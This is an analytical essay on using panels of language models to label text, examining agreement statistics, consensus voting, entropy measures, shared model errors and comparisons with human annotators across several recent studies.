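1. The researcher writes a codebook for a closed set of labels, of which each text gets exactly one. It should define every label, give typical cases, explain the boundaries between labels and cover unusual texts.
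2. Between 10 and 15 models from different developers label every text, and the researcher calculates Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha above 0.8 indicates strong reliability, and one below 0.6 means that the researcher should rewrite the prompt or change the panel.
3. A majority vote produces the consensus labels. The software breaks ties alphabetically.
4. The researcher calculates two more figures from the votes. *Alignment with consensus* is the share of texts on which one model's label matches the consensus label, and the protocol treats it as an estimate of that model's skill. *Skill-weighted entropy* is an average entropy for the whole task that takes those skill estimates into account. High alignment with low entropy supports confidence in the labels. Low alignment with high entropy calls for caution, a better prompt or human arbitration, in which a person decides the disputed labels.

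De-Marcos and colleagues chose a plain majority vote partly because earlier studies found that it beats methods such as Dawid and Skene's when 10 to 20 fairly good labellers vote. But Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin (2024), in *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit*, found that Dawid and Skene's method was 2.8 to 7.9 percentage points more accurate than majority vote on three of four real datasets labelled by crowd workers, and 1.5 points less accurate on the fourth. The AI-CROWD test did not include Dawid and Skene's method.

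### Results on four datasets

The test used 1,000 texts from each of four public datasets with human labels. AG News contains news stories on four topics, and IMDb contains positive and negative film reviews. DBpedia-14 contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, such as companies, plants and albums. SciCite contains passages from scientific papers that cite other work, labeled by whether the citation gives background, uses a method or compares results.

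The eleven models were small and medium-sized, were available in December 2025, and did little or no reasoning before they answered. They labelled SciCite twice, once with a prompt that defined each of the three labels in a sentence and once with a prompt that only named them. The averages in the sixth column come from the accuracy figures that de-Marcos and colleagues give for each model.

| Task | Labels | Alpha | Mean entropy | Consensus accuracy | Average model | Best model |
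|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia-14 | 14 | 0.928 | 0.442 | 98.5% | 94.5% | 98.7% |
| IMDb | 2 | 0.909 | 0.205 | 95.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| AG News | 4 | 0.902 | 0.388 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 91.3% |
| SciCite, labels defined | 3 | 0.681 | 1.108 | 78.4% | 73.7% | 81.6% |
| SciCite, labels only named | 3 | 0.568 | 1.447 | 74.9% | 68.0% | 76.3% |

The results broadly support the protocol. The citation task has the lowest agreement and the lowest accuracy, and all five rows rank in the same order by alpha as by consensus accuracy. But there are only five rows, and the difference in alpha between IMDb and AG News is too small to be meaningful. The ranking by entropy matches accuracy less well, with DBpedia-14 behind both IMDb and AG News.

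The comparison of prompts is probably the most useful result for someone without gold labels. Removing the definitions lowered alpha by 0.11 and consensus accuracy by 3.5 points, so a researcher could have identified the better prompt from the votes alone. The average model lost 5.7 points, so voting offset some of the loss. Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek's model, however, did slightly better without the definitions. The shorter prompt also added a rule for passages with several citations, so the definitions may not account for the whole difference.

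The 0.6 threshold is less informative than it looks because it separates two SciCite prompts with similar error rates. It would accept labels with an error rate of 21.6% and reject labels with an error rate of 25.1%. IMDb and AG News both pass the 0.8 threshold, although 4.8% of the IMDb labels and 12.6% of the AG News labels are wrong.

The consensus never beat the best single model. Its advantage over the average model was largest on SciCite and smallest on AG News, where voting among eleven models added only about one point.

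### Nearly equal agreement and unequal accuracy

The chance correction explains a little of the contrast between AG News and IMDb. If the models used each task's labels about equally often, these alphas correspond to raw agreement of about 93% on AG News, which has four labels, and about 95% on IMDb, which has two.

The models often made the same mistakes. The average model mislabeled 13.7% of the AG News stories. Two such models would disagree on at least 24% of the stories if their errors were independent, but the actual models disagreed on about 7%. On the IMDb film reviews, independent models would have disagreed on 12% of the texts, while the actual models disagreed on about 5%. Because the reviews have only two possible labels, these figures are enough to calculate the average correlation between the models' errors. It is about 0.62, which makes the eleven models equivalent to roughly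 1.5 independent votes. The IMDb labels are better than the AG News labels because each model made fewer mistakes, not because the models corrected one another.

The AG News prompt may have encouraged shared errors. It asked for the "primary topic or theme" of a story and listed World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech without defining them, although the protocol's first step calls for definitions. A story about a software company's profits could be business or technology. If most models choose one label for such stories and the gold data uses the other, the panel will agree closely but have low accuracy.

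Some of the gold labels may also be wrong. De-Marcos and colleagues mention this for all four datasets but did not recheck any labels. The consensus contradicts the gold label on 126 AG News stories. It would have to be right on 78 of them for its true accuracy on AG News to equal its measured accuracy on IMDb.

Random errors in the gold labels may explain some of the 126 stories where the consensus differed from the gold label, but not all. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the gold labels on 39 more stories than the consensus did, so it gave the gold label on at least 39 of the 126. A model would be unlikely to match random annotation errors that often. More likely, the gold labels for those stories follow a convention that Gemini applied and most of the other models didn't. Gemini may also have seen the labels during training, since AG News has been public since 2015.

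### Alignment with consensus as a measure of skill

The AG News results also show how alignment with consensus can fail as a measure of skill. The table compares them with the results for DBpedia-14, where this measure worked.

| Model | AG News alignment | AG News accuracy | DBpedia-14 alignment | DBpedia-14 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97.4% | 86.2% | 97.8% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.9% | 84.6% | 98.9% | 97.7% |
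| GPT-5.1 | 96.8% | 86.4% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Mistral Small | 96.6% | 87.2% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 95.9% | 85.4% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.7% | 85.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.3% | 88.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.2% | 90.4% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek | 93.8% | 82.8% | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.6% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 88.7% |
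| GPT-5 nano | 89.7% | 81.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On AG News, Grok 4.1 Fast was closest to the consensus but less accurate. It disagreed with the consensus on only 26 stories, so it must have shared at least 100 of the 126 consensus errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate model, ranked second to last in alignment, disagreeing with the consensus on 64 stories. By the gold labels, it was right on between 39 and 51 of those.

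Gemini 2.5 Flash also had low alignment on DBpedia-14, where it was one of the weakest models. A researcher with only the votes couldn't tell the two cases apart. De-Marcos and colleagues suggest that future panels might use alignment to drop models or weight their votes. Dropping the least aligned models would remove the four weakest first on DBpedia-14, but on AG News the best model would be among the first removed.

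A model's alignment with the consensus can differ from its accuracy only because of texts the consensus labels wrongly, so the gap between the two can't exceed the consensus error rate, which is 1.5% on DBpedia-14 and 12.6% on AG News. Alignment is guaranteed to be close to accuracy only when the consensus labels are good, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

A large gap doesn't always ruin the ranking. The rank correlation between alignment and accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is 0.97 on DBpedia-14, 0.85 on IMDb, 0.77 and 0.93 on the two versions of SciCite, and −0.01 on AG News. Alignment still ranked the models fairly well on SciCite, probably because they differed so much in skill, with accuracy ranging from 54% to 76% on the shorter prompt.

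Alignment overestimated accuracy for every model in all five conditions, by an average of 13 points on SciCite. The measure is circular because the consensus comes from all the models, so each model helps set the standard it is scored against. De-Marcos and colleagues cite the same fact as the reason the measure "avoids circularity".

The *Guide* (2022) from Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, warns that majority votes overestimate the skill of human labellers, because a labeller gets credit for agreeing with the majority even when the majority is wrong. The method still worked quite well in Toloka's own example, where crowd workers labelled film reviews. Agreement with the majority accounted for 66% of the variation in the workers' true accuracy. Their scores on questions with known answers accounted for only 24%, because each worker had answered too few of those questions for the scores to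 be reliable.

Weighting votes by agreement with the majority also helped a little in Ustalov and colleagues' tests, by up to 2.1 points on the four real datasets. Human crowds often include people who answer carelessly, and agreement with the majority identifies them well. On AG News, even the weakest of the eleven models was right on 81% of the stories, so there was less unreliable labeling to detect. The differences that mattered were between a common reading of a story and a better one.

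### Agreement by task in an earlier generation of models

In 2023, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave five labelling tasks to four open models related to Google's T5 and found that agreement differed sharply by task. On English texts, alpha was 0.70 for the sentiment of a review, 0.48 for its topic, 0.23 for the reviewer's gender, 0.21 for hate speech and −0.15 for the reviewer's age. The researchers said they could not tell whether the tasks with high agreement were easier or whether the models were all wrong in the same direction.

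Their accuracy figures suggest that the second explanation applies in part to sentiment. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which gives each label a score and averages the scores. Each score combines the share of the label's true cases that the models found with how often the label was right when they used it. The majority labels scored 0.50 for sentiment, compared with 0.33 for random guessing, and 0.62 for gender, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. The sentiment labels were poor even though agreement was three times as high on sentiment as on gender.

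This result could have arisen because the models all tended to avoid answering "neutral". The dataset had equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive reviews, defined by ratings of one, three and five stars. A model that labelled every negative and positive review correctly but never used "neutral" would score about 0.53, and the four models scored between 0.45 and 0.55. Three-star reviews often contain praise or complaints, so models that judge the text would easily label them positive or negative, and would often choose the same label.

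The study also estimated each model's reliability from the votes using MACE, a method similar in purpose to Dawid and Skene's. Overall, the estimates closely matched the models' real performance, with a rank correlation of 0.93. On sentiment, however, Tk-Instruct scored best but ranked only third of four by estimated reliability in English, German and French. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similarly underrated on AG News in a panel two years newer, so better models have not removed the problem.

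### What skill-weighted entropy measures

De-Marcos and colleagues describe skill-weighted entropy as giving models with higher alignment a larger share of the vote. If that were all it did, a unanimous text would still score zero, and the scores on IMDb would be almost the same as plain vote entropy, since every model's weight there was between 0.935 and 0.991.

The published entropy figures are too high for that. An alpha of 0.568 with three labels means that two models disagree on at most 29% of the texts. This limits the mean vote entropy to about 0.75 bits, but the reported mean is 1.447. On IMDb, the same reasoning gives a maximum of about 0.11 bits, and the reported mean is 0.205.

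The study used Crowd-Kit, an open-source library for combining labels, to calculate its skill estimates and consensus labels. The library's uncertainty function also accepts a skill for each labeller. According to Toloka's *crowdkit.metrics.data._classification.uncertainty*, the function converts the votes into a probability for each label and calculates the entropy of those probabilities. In its worked example, where every labeller has a skill of 1, a unanimous item scores 0 and an even split between two labellers scores 0.693, or ln 2, which shows that the function uses natural logarithms.

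When a labeller's skill is below 1, the entropy depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For a related measure, Toloka assumes that a labeller with a skill of 0.95 is right with probability 0.95 and divides the other 0.05 equally among the other labels. Suppose the entropy function does the same and averages the probabilities over the labellers. If eleven models with a skill of 0.95 all call a film review positive, "positive" gets a probability of 0.95 and "negative" gets 0.05. The entropy is then 0.20 in natural logarithms, or 0.29 bits, even though the vote is unanimous. With fourteen labels, the same unanimous vote would have an entropy of 0.33 in natural logarithms.

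The IMDb results confirm that unanimous texts received entropy scores above zero. The models departed from the consensus 318 times in total, so at least 682 of the 1,000 reviews had a unanimous vote. If all of those scored zero, the remaining reviews would have to average at least 0.64 for the overall mean to be 0.205. The standard error of the mean would then be at least 0.009, but de-Marcos and colleagues report 0.005. The scores must therefore be closer together, with unanimous reviews well above zero.

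This minimum makes comparisons between tasks misleading. With the panel's average alignment on each task, the assumed rule would give a text that every model labelled the same way a score of 0.13 on IMDb, 0.25 on AG News, 0.30 on DBpedia-14, and 0.50 and 0.62 on the two versions of SciCite. The reported means follow the same order. Some of the apparent disagreement on DBpedia-14 therefore comes from having fourteen labels and four weak models, and would appear even on entries where all the models agreed.

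The rule does not explain why both SciCite means exceed 1.099, the maximum entropy for three labels in natural logarithms. The researchers may have used base-2 logarithms, for which the maximum is 1.585, or counted additional labels. They recorded unusable answers as "response_error", but one additional label would raise the natural-logarithm maximum only to 1.386, still below 1.447. The figures therefore can't serve as benchmarks for another panel. The bus researcher would do better to report plain vote entropy, with its unit and the number of models.

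The weighting does less harm within one dataset. When the models have similar skills, it raises the scores of unanimous texts but barely changes how the texts rank, so a human reader would review much the same texts as with plain vote entropy.

De-Marcos and colleagues recommend human arbitration for high-entropy texts but did not test it. They report only the mean entropy of each dataset and don't compare label accuracy between high-entropy and low-entropy texts. Their results therefore can't show how many of the 216 wrong SciCite labels an arbitrator would have seen, or how many of the disputed citations had only one defensible label.

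## Telling an ambiguous item from a mistake the models share

When models disagree about an item, their votes can't show whether it has one right answer. A single gold label can't show this either, because other careful people might have chosen differently. Several studies have therefore collected labels from two or more people working independently, and compared the items that divide the people with those that divide the models. There are four possible cases:

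| | People agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | A clear item if both groups chose the same label, and probably a shared error if they did not | An ambiguous item on which the models share a habit or a default |
| Models disagree | A clear item that some of the models are too weak to label | An ambiguous item or an unclear rule |

These are only the most likely explanations, partly because most studies use two or three readers. If 70% of careful readers would choose one label for a text and 30% would choose another, three readers picked at random will still all agree 37% of the time.

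### When models and people both disagree

Nakamura and colleagues repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 randomly chosen texts from each. They used 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. They did not discuss hard cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

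The table separates the seven tasks on which the three people had a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.4 from the seven on which it was lower. For the last two rows, the researchers set aside one person's labels, checked whether the other two people agreed, and then compared the models' labels with the ones set aside.

| | Human alpha above 0.4 | Human alpha below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which the three people agreed | 565 | 440 |
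| Texts on which they split | 135 | 260 |
| Gini impurity of the models' votes where people agreed | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Gini impurity where people split | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| Models' match with the third person where the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' match with the third person where the other two split | 66% | 65% |

Among 13 models, a Gini impurity of 0.25 is close to that of an 11–2 vote. The models were therefore much more divided on the texts that people disagreed about, but were usually far from evenly split.

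Random slips by the human coders can't explain this, because they would give the models no reason to disagree on the same texts. But the texts might be difficult and still have a right answer that an expert would see. To check, Nakamura and colleagues asked five specialists to label texts from two of the tasks. Pairs of specialists agreed 93% of the time on the texts that divided the models least, but only 60% of the time on those that divided the models most, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The samples were small, at 20 texts per task, but expertise did not settle most of the disputed texts.

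One task shows what the specialists may have had difficulty with. Coders had to decide whether a speech at the United Nations treated climate change as a security issue. The study's list of unambiguous texts includes a speech that calls climate change "a risk to development, security and peace". Its list of ambiguous texts includes a speech about the Maldives, which says environmental damage threatens "the very survival of our people" but never mentions security. Whether a threat to survival counts as a security issue depends on the codebook, so a new rule could resolve the ambiguity.

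Nakamura and colleagues tested such a change on a task about advice that officials gave US presidents during Cold War crises. Three coders had to decide whether the advice dealt with the adversary's politics, and at first their alpha was about 0.27. The researchers then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the same coders relabelled the same texts, alpha rose to 0.64. Several recent models also reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders.

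Under the new codebook, the three coders disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with one another, so the new rules do not seem to have raised agreement by reducing the concept to keywords.

Ambiguous texts are hard to identify without labelling them. Nakamura and colleagues tested six features, including length, rare words, hedging and negation, and found only that people disagreed more about longer texts. They suspect that ambiguity depends on how a passage relates to a particular rule. For example, labels in one task on emotive language in parliament depended on whether routine thanks and praise should count as emotive.

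The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task. They too disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Their Gini impurity was 0.14 higher on the ten most disputed texts per task than on the ten least disputed. But they agreed with the three coders less than the models did. In the two tasks that the specialists also labelled, crowd workers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on texts the models largely agreed on and 66% on the disputed ones, so their disagreement is little help in finding ambiguous texts.

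### When models disagree but people agree

Human disagreement accounts for only part of the disagreement between models. The three human coders were unanimous on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts. The models were usually close to unanimous on these texts too, but there are so many of these texts that they contribute 47% of the total vote entropy. People are therefore more likely to disagree about a text with high entropy, but many texts that divide a panel of models are clear to people.

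Weak models can also cause disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the codebook for the Cold War task, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people less than before, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions. A panel containing such models could split on texts that the new rules had made clear.

In this case the majority label is often right, and the researcher should check the models before changing the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. This requires a small set of texts that several people have labelled. Without such a set, a researcher might drop a good model that often disagrees with the others, as could have happened to Gemini 2.5 Flash on AG News.

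Asking one model repeatedly is a less dependable way to find texts that people disagree on. Nakamura and colleagues ran each of seven models ten times on every text. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that the human coders disagreed on and on 11% of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2% and 1%, so its consistency was almost no help in judging whether a text was clear.

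Emotion labels give a similar result. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had each of four models label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The entropy of a model's answers had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels. A much smaller classifier trained on human labels from the same collection reached 0.47. A model's uncertainty therefore seems to resemble human disagreement only when the model has examples of how people label that kind of text.

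### When models and people both agree

A label is most trustworthy when the models and the people all choose the same one. The speech about "development, security and peace" is probably such a case. On the texts where Nakamura and colleagues' models disagreed least, a specialist and a model gave the same label about 90% of the time.

But each group can also agree on a different label. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, studied 100 short segments of online mathematics tutoring in which a student had answered incorrectly. The labeller had to say why, choosing one of five explanations:

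- The student was uncertain.
- The student used numbers from another problem.
- The student chose the wrong operation.
- The student had a wrong mathematical idea, which the codebook calls a "conceptual gap".
- The student had the right method but slipped in carrying it out.

A sixth label, "not applicable", was for segments with too little information for a diagnosis.

Two researchers labelled the segments independently and disagreed on 29. They then discussed those 29 and settled on a label for each without seeing the models' answers. The three models received the full codebook and 17 worked examples. Each model labelled every segment three times, and a vote among its three runs decided its label.

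| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers before discussion | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and the final human labels | 0.524 |
| Claude Opus 5 and the final human labels | 0.559 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the final human labels | 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the three models and the final human labels | 0.568 |
| Pairs of models | 0.755 to 0.781 |

The models agreed with one another much more than with the human labels, and their majority vote did no better than the best of them. A rough calculation from the kappas shows why. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label to about 86 of the 100 segments, but GPT-5.6 Terra matched the human label on only about 67, so the two models agreed with each other and contradicted the human label on at least 19. Using a stronger model didn't help either, since Gemini 3.6 Flash with maximum reasoning scored 0.594.

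For each of the other five labels, the models' most common mistake was to choose "conceptual gap" instead. They chose it for 61% of the procedural slips and 35% of the segments that should have been "not applicable". In one segment, the student says "6 divided by 2 is 3", continues, and is cut off before giving an answer. The researchers decided there was too little to judge, but all three models chose "conceptual gap".

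Someone could defend the models' label for that segment, since the student's next words are confused. The overall pattern is harder to defend as a set of reasonable alternative readings. Across 300 labels, the three models did not use "not applicable" about 38 times when the researchers had, and used it only about 4 times when the researchers had not. If the label were merely vague, the differences would run more evenly in both directions. This imbalance suggests a tendency the models share, but it alone does not show whether the models are too quick to diagnose or the researchers too cautious.

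Which way models lean depends on the task. The tutoring models had a label for doubtful cases but seldom used it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), most models erred towards caution, and their most common disagreement with a human annotator was to answer "hard to say" when the person had chosen a side. The paper also found that models gave this answer more often when the three annotators disagreed, so a label for doubtful cases can reveal ambiguity that a forced choice would hide.

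The tutoring study is small, and its authors deliberately oversampled the mistakes that are hardest to tell apart, so its kappas don't estimate performance on ordinary tutoring. Two of the labels apply to only six segments each. The human labels are also uncertain, given the 29 initial disagreements. While the team was developing the codebook, the two researchers gave more than 500 labels between them to segments from a separate set of 330, and they may have learned conventions that the codebook doesn't state.

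*Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) also found the same problem in a task with fewer possible answers, where three models and three people made yes-or-no judgements about emotion in text. The models were unanimous on 85.2% of items. On passages where all three models agreed, their label matched the human majority only 65.8% of the time.

### When models agree but people disagree

A contested item can also look clear when all the models agree on it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes an astronomy pilot in which AI systems proposed research questions using only papers published before a cut-off date. Raters then read later abstracts and decided whether astronomers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it.

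A non-expert and a professional annotation team independently labelled 90 questions, and the kappa between them was 0.17. Five models labelled the same questions, with pairwise kappas between 0.20 and 0.71. No model had a kappa above 0.26 with either human rater.

GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had a kappa of 0.71, but they are a poor example of real agreement because both almost never chose "answered" and in effect reduced the four labels to two. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used all four labels and still agreed on 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. A researcher who checked only the agreement between these two models would have thought the labels far more reliable than the human raters' results suggest.

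Mao blames the definitions more than the models. The codebook did not make clear how much progress counts as an answer, and the non-expert labeled 33 questions "answered" and far fewer "ignored" than the professional team did. With only two human raters, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions and how much from the non-expert's lack of background. But the models also agreed poorly with the professional team, so replacing the non-expert would not have eliminated the disagreement between models and humans.

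Models may agree on an unclear task because they rely on what the label names usually mean. Mao had GPT-4.1 label the questions again after replacing the names with neutral codes and leaving the definitions unchanged. The new labels matched its earlier ones with a kappa of 0.57, compared with at least 0.91 when it repeated the task with the original names. The bus researcher could run the same test by calling the labels A, B and C. If many items then get a different label, the models were relying partly on the usual meaning of "negative" instead of the codebook's definition.

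Models also agreed with each other more than people did in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which classified the types of statement people make when trying to persuade someone. Two models had a kappa of 0.751 on the full dataset, while two human annotators had a kappa of 0.450 on a sample of 100 items. Nakamura and colleagues' figures imply that, on the seven tasks where people agreed least, two models gave the same label about 85% of the time, compared with 75% for two people.

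In this case, another researcher may be able to reproduce the labels with the same models, but that researcher's readers might reasonably reject many of them.

### What to compare the labels with

The two main studies have compatible results, although their titles and conclusions seem to conflict. Nakamura and colleagues argue that models label text about as well as attentive people, while Cohn and colleagues warn against trusting agreement between models. But disagreement between models can be a useful sign of ambiguity even if agreement doesn't show that a label is valid.

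Nakamura and colleagues' main test is whether models agree with people about as much as people agree with one another. The tutoring models would come close to passing it. Their kappas with the final human labels ranged from 0.524 to 0.597, and the two researchers' initial kappa with each other was 0.588. But the test measures how often models differ from people, not whether the models all differ in the same direction.

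The main dispute is over what to compare the labels with. Nakamura and colleagues argue that when a person and a model apply the same written rules and disagree, the human label should not automatically take priority. On a dataset of political violence in Pakistan, Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of 0.67 with the original labels, while the three researchers averaged 0.46. Treating the researchers' labels as correct would have counted as errors many model answers that were better by the original coders' standard.

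Their evidence has limits. The three coders had no training or practice on the tasks, which probably lowered their agreement and made it easier for models to match. Each task had only 100 texts. The researchers also reconstructed most of the codebooks from published articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, which may have produced instructions that suit models. But they found similar results on three further tasks with the original codebooks, so the reconstruction is unlikely to fully explain the results.

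Cohn and colleagues used the labels that two researchers reached after discussion. These labels are a better reference than one person's first answer, but comparing the models' agreement with them to the researchers' initial kappa makes the models look better than they are. If the researchers kept the 71 labels they had initially agreed on and settled each dispute in favour of one of them, their original labels matched the final ones about 85% of the time on average, while the models matched about 70%. This comparison favours the researchers, since they wrote the reference. Comparing the models with a third person who took no part in the discussion would be fairer.

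*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three software engineering datasets in which several people had rated each item. On one measure of how well programmers explained a change to their code, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the median human rating, while the people had an alpha of 0.69 with one another. This comparison favored GPT-4 because a median removes some of the individual raters' noise, so anyone compared with it gets a higher score. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the others, the human score rose to 0.78.

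*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also shows that selecting items that people disagree on can give a model an apparent advantage. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the median rating much more than the human raters agreed with one another. The researchers then put a person in the model's place and used only the other raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The person had an equally large advantage. Much of the effect came from choosing items that those particular raters had disagreed on.

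After these corrections, the best model from each original study agreed with people less than people agreed with one another on all three datasets, though the difference was small and uncertain on one. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not do consistently better. Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models match people may therefore not extend from yes-or-no tasks to ratings on a scale.

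The apparent cause of disagreement can depend on what the labels are compared with. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed human labels in two ways. When it assumed one correct label per text, differences between texts explained relatively more of the errors. When it compared each annotator's labels with that annotator's own later judgements, almost all the variation was between annotators rather than texts. On the second view, collecting more labels would not settle the disagreement, because people apply stable personal standards.

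The right reference depends on what the label is meant to describe. Some labels describe a fact about a person, such as whether a student misunderstands division, and a tutor who can see the student's written work has better evidence of that than anyone reading a transcript. Other labels depend on how the researcher defines a term, as when coders judge whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue. If the codebook leaves the answer open, even a careful human coder has no special knowledge of it. The bus comments raise both kinds of question. The passenger who wrote "worth every penny" knows whether it was a joke, but only the researcher can decide whether a mixed comment counts as negative.

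### Estimating how much error comes from the task

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from an ambiguous task. Two people who did not help create the reference labels each label a small sample, using the same instructions as the model. If they also make many errors, the method attributes part of the model's error to the task.

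If people are wrong on a share *h* of the items and the model on a share *m*, the part due to the task is

*hm* / (*h* + *m*)

The method attributes the rest of *m* to the model. It does the calculation separately for labels one step from the reference on an ordered scale, which suggest a vague boundary, and for labels further away, which suggest a misunderstanding of the concept. If people are one step off on 15% of items and the model on 30%, the method attributes 10 percentage points of the model's error to the task and 20 to the model.

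Xu and colleagues tested this on four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the improvement was in error due to the model. Error due to the task differed by less than one percentage point between the two. Better prompts had the same effect. They conclude that better models and prompts can't remove errors caused by an ambiguous task.

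That conclusion is plausible, but the formula would produce much the same result whether or not it was true. If the error rate of the model in the example falls from 30% to 20%, the part due to the task falls only from 10 points to 8.6, while the part due to the model falls from 20 to 11.4. Whenever the model makes more errors than people do, at least three-quarters of any improvement shows up in the model's part.

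The formula also does not account for whether people and models make errors on the same items. If both give the same wrong label to the same 20% of items, the formula still attributes half of the model's errors to the model itself. It also requires correct reference labels, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may not exist for such tasks. A researcher can learn more from the human labels themselves than from the formula, by checking which items people disagree on and whether the model errs on those or on others.

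Asking people for their reasons is a more direct approach. *EVADE* (2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset in which annotators explain their labels and each explanation is then judged on whether it supports the label. If two labels for one item both have a valid explanation, the item is ambiguous. If a label has none, it is probably an error, however many annotators or models chose it. The bus researcher could ask each model for a one-sentence reason and have a person judge the reasons for a sample of comments. A model that explains "worth every penny" as satisfaction with the fare has taken a joke literally, and reading five such explanations would reveal the mistake even though the vote was unanimous.

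### What a majority label loses

*Human label variation* occurs when people give different but plausible labels to the same item. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes it from annotation error, which comes from carelessness, misread instructions or technical faults. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between answers from AI systems. The annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

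Using the majority label counts the minority's answers as errors. Inoshita and colleagues give the example of a sarcastic comment that one reader finds amusing, another reads as annoyed, and a third calls neutral. The Reddit dataset they used has 28 possible labels, and all the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments. Giving each comment one label would discard most of what the dataset records about how people read the comments.

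The loss can distort a comparison even when every majority label is defensible. Suppose the bus data contain 100 mixed comments from before the fare rise and 100 from after it, and that 45% of readers would call each earlier comment negative and 55% would call each later one negative. The majority labels would show no negative comments before the rise and 100 after it, although readers' opinions differ by only ten percentage points. If the figures were 60% and 90%, the majority labels would show no change.

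Voting also makes labels look more reliable. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, taking the majority among models raised their alpha with individual people by about 0.07 on average, and taking the majority among people raised it by about 0.08. The researchers warn that this does not necessarily make the labels more accurate, because a vote can override a minority reading that is just as defensible. They suggest calculating the range of results that the ambiguous texts allow instead of forcing each text into one category.

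Keeping the models' vote shares instead of the winning label would not solve the problem, because those shares can differ greatly from people's. Three of the four models that Inoshita and colleagues tested chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, and "neutral" 12 to 14 points less often. Labels from those three models would show more disapproval than human readers see, whether the researcher kept the majority label or the vote shares.

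## Sending the most disputed items to human reviewers

A researcher who needs one label for each item, but can't afford to have people label everything, can use the votes to decide which items people should read:

1. Calculate each item's vote entropy and rank the items from most to least disputed.
2. Choose a cut-off, such as every item without a unanimous vote, or a budget, such as 200 items.
3. Give the selected items and the codebook to one or more people.
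4. Replace the consensus labels of those items with the people's labels, and keep the other consensus labels.

Vote entropy doesn't measure how much an error would matter. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should also depend on an error's impact, the cost of checking it and whether a reviewer could fix it. A bus researcher who only wants to count complaints could skip comments that split the panel between neutral and positive, since neither label marks a complaint.

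### What the reviewers see

Reviewers who see the models' labels may accept them without judging the item independently. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model's suggestions swayed crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but left open whether experts would be swayed less. The risk is probably greatest on disputed items, where the text gives a reviewer less reason to reject a suggestion. A reviewer who chooses "neutral" because four of five models did adds no independent evidence about the correct label.

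Some studies therefore hide earlier labels from the reviewers. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled each disputed example separately, in shuffled order, without seeing any earlier label.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) instead showed a human arbitrator both models' labels, in shuffled order and without the models' names. The models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 800 claims that peer reviewers had made about machine learning papers. They labelled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined, once from the authors' discussion with the reviewers and once from the paper itself. The arbitrator settled each disagreement and could give a third label if both models were wrong.

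| Evidence used | Disagreements | GPT-5-mini upheld | Claude Sonnet 4.6 upheld | Neither upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 320 of 800 | 158 (49%) | 136 (43%) | 26 (8%) |
| Paper | 341 of 800 | 168 (49%) | 137 (40%) | 35 (10%) |

Always trusting the better model would have left about half of the disputed claims with a wrong label. An arbitrator who had to pick one of the two candidate labels would have been wrong on at least 8% to 10% of them. The real share may be higher, because seeing two candidates can discourage people from thinking of a third.

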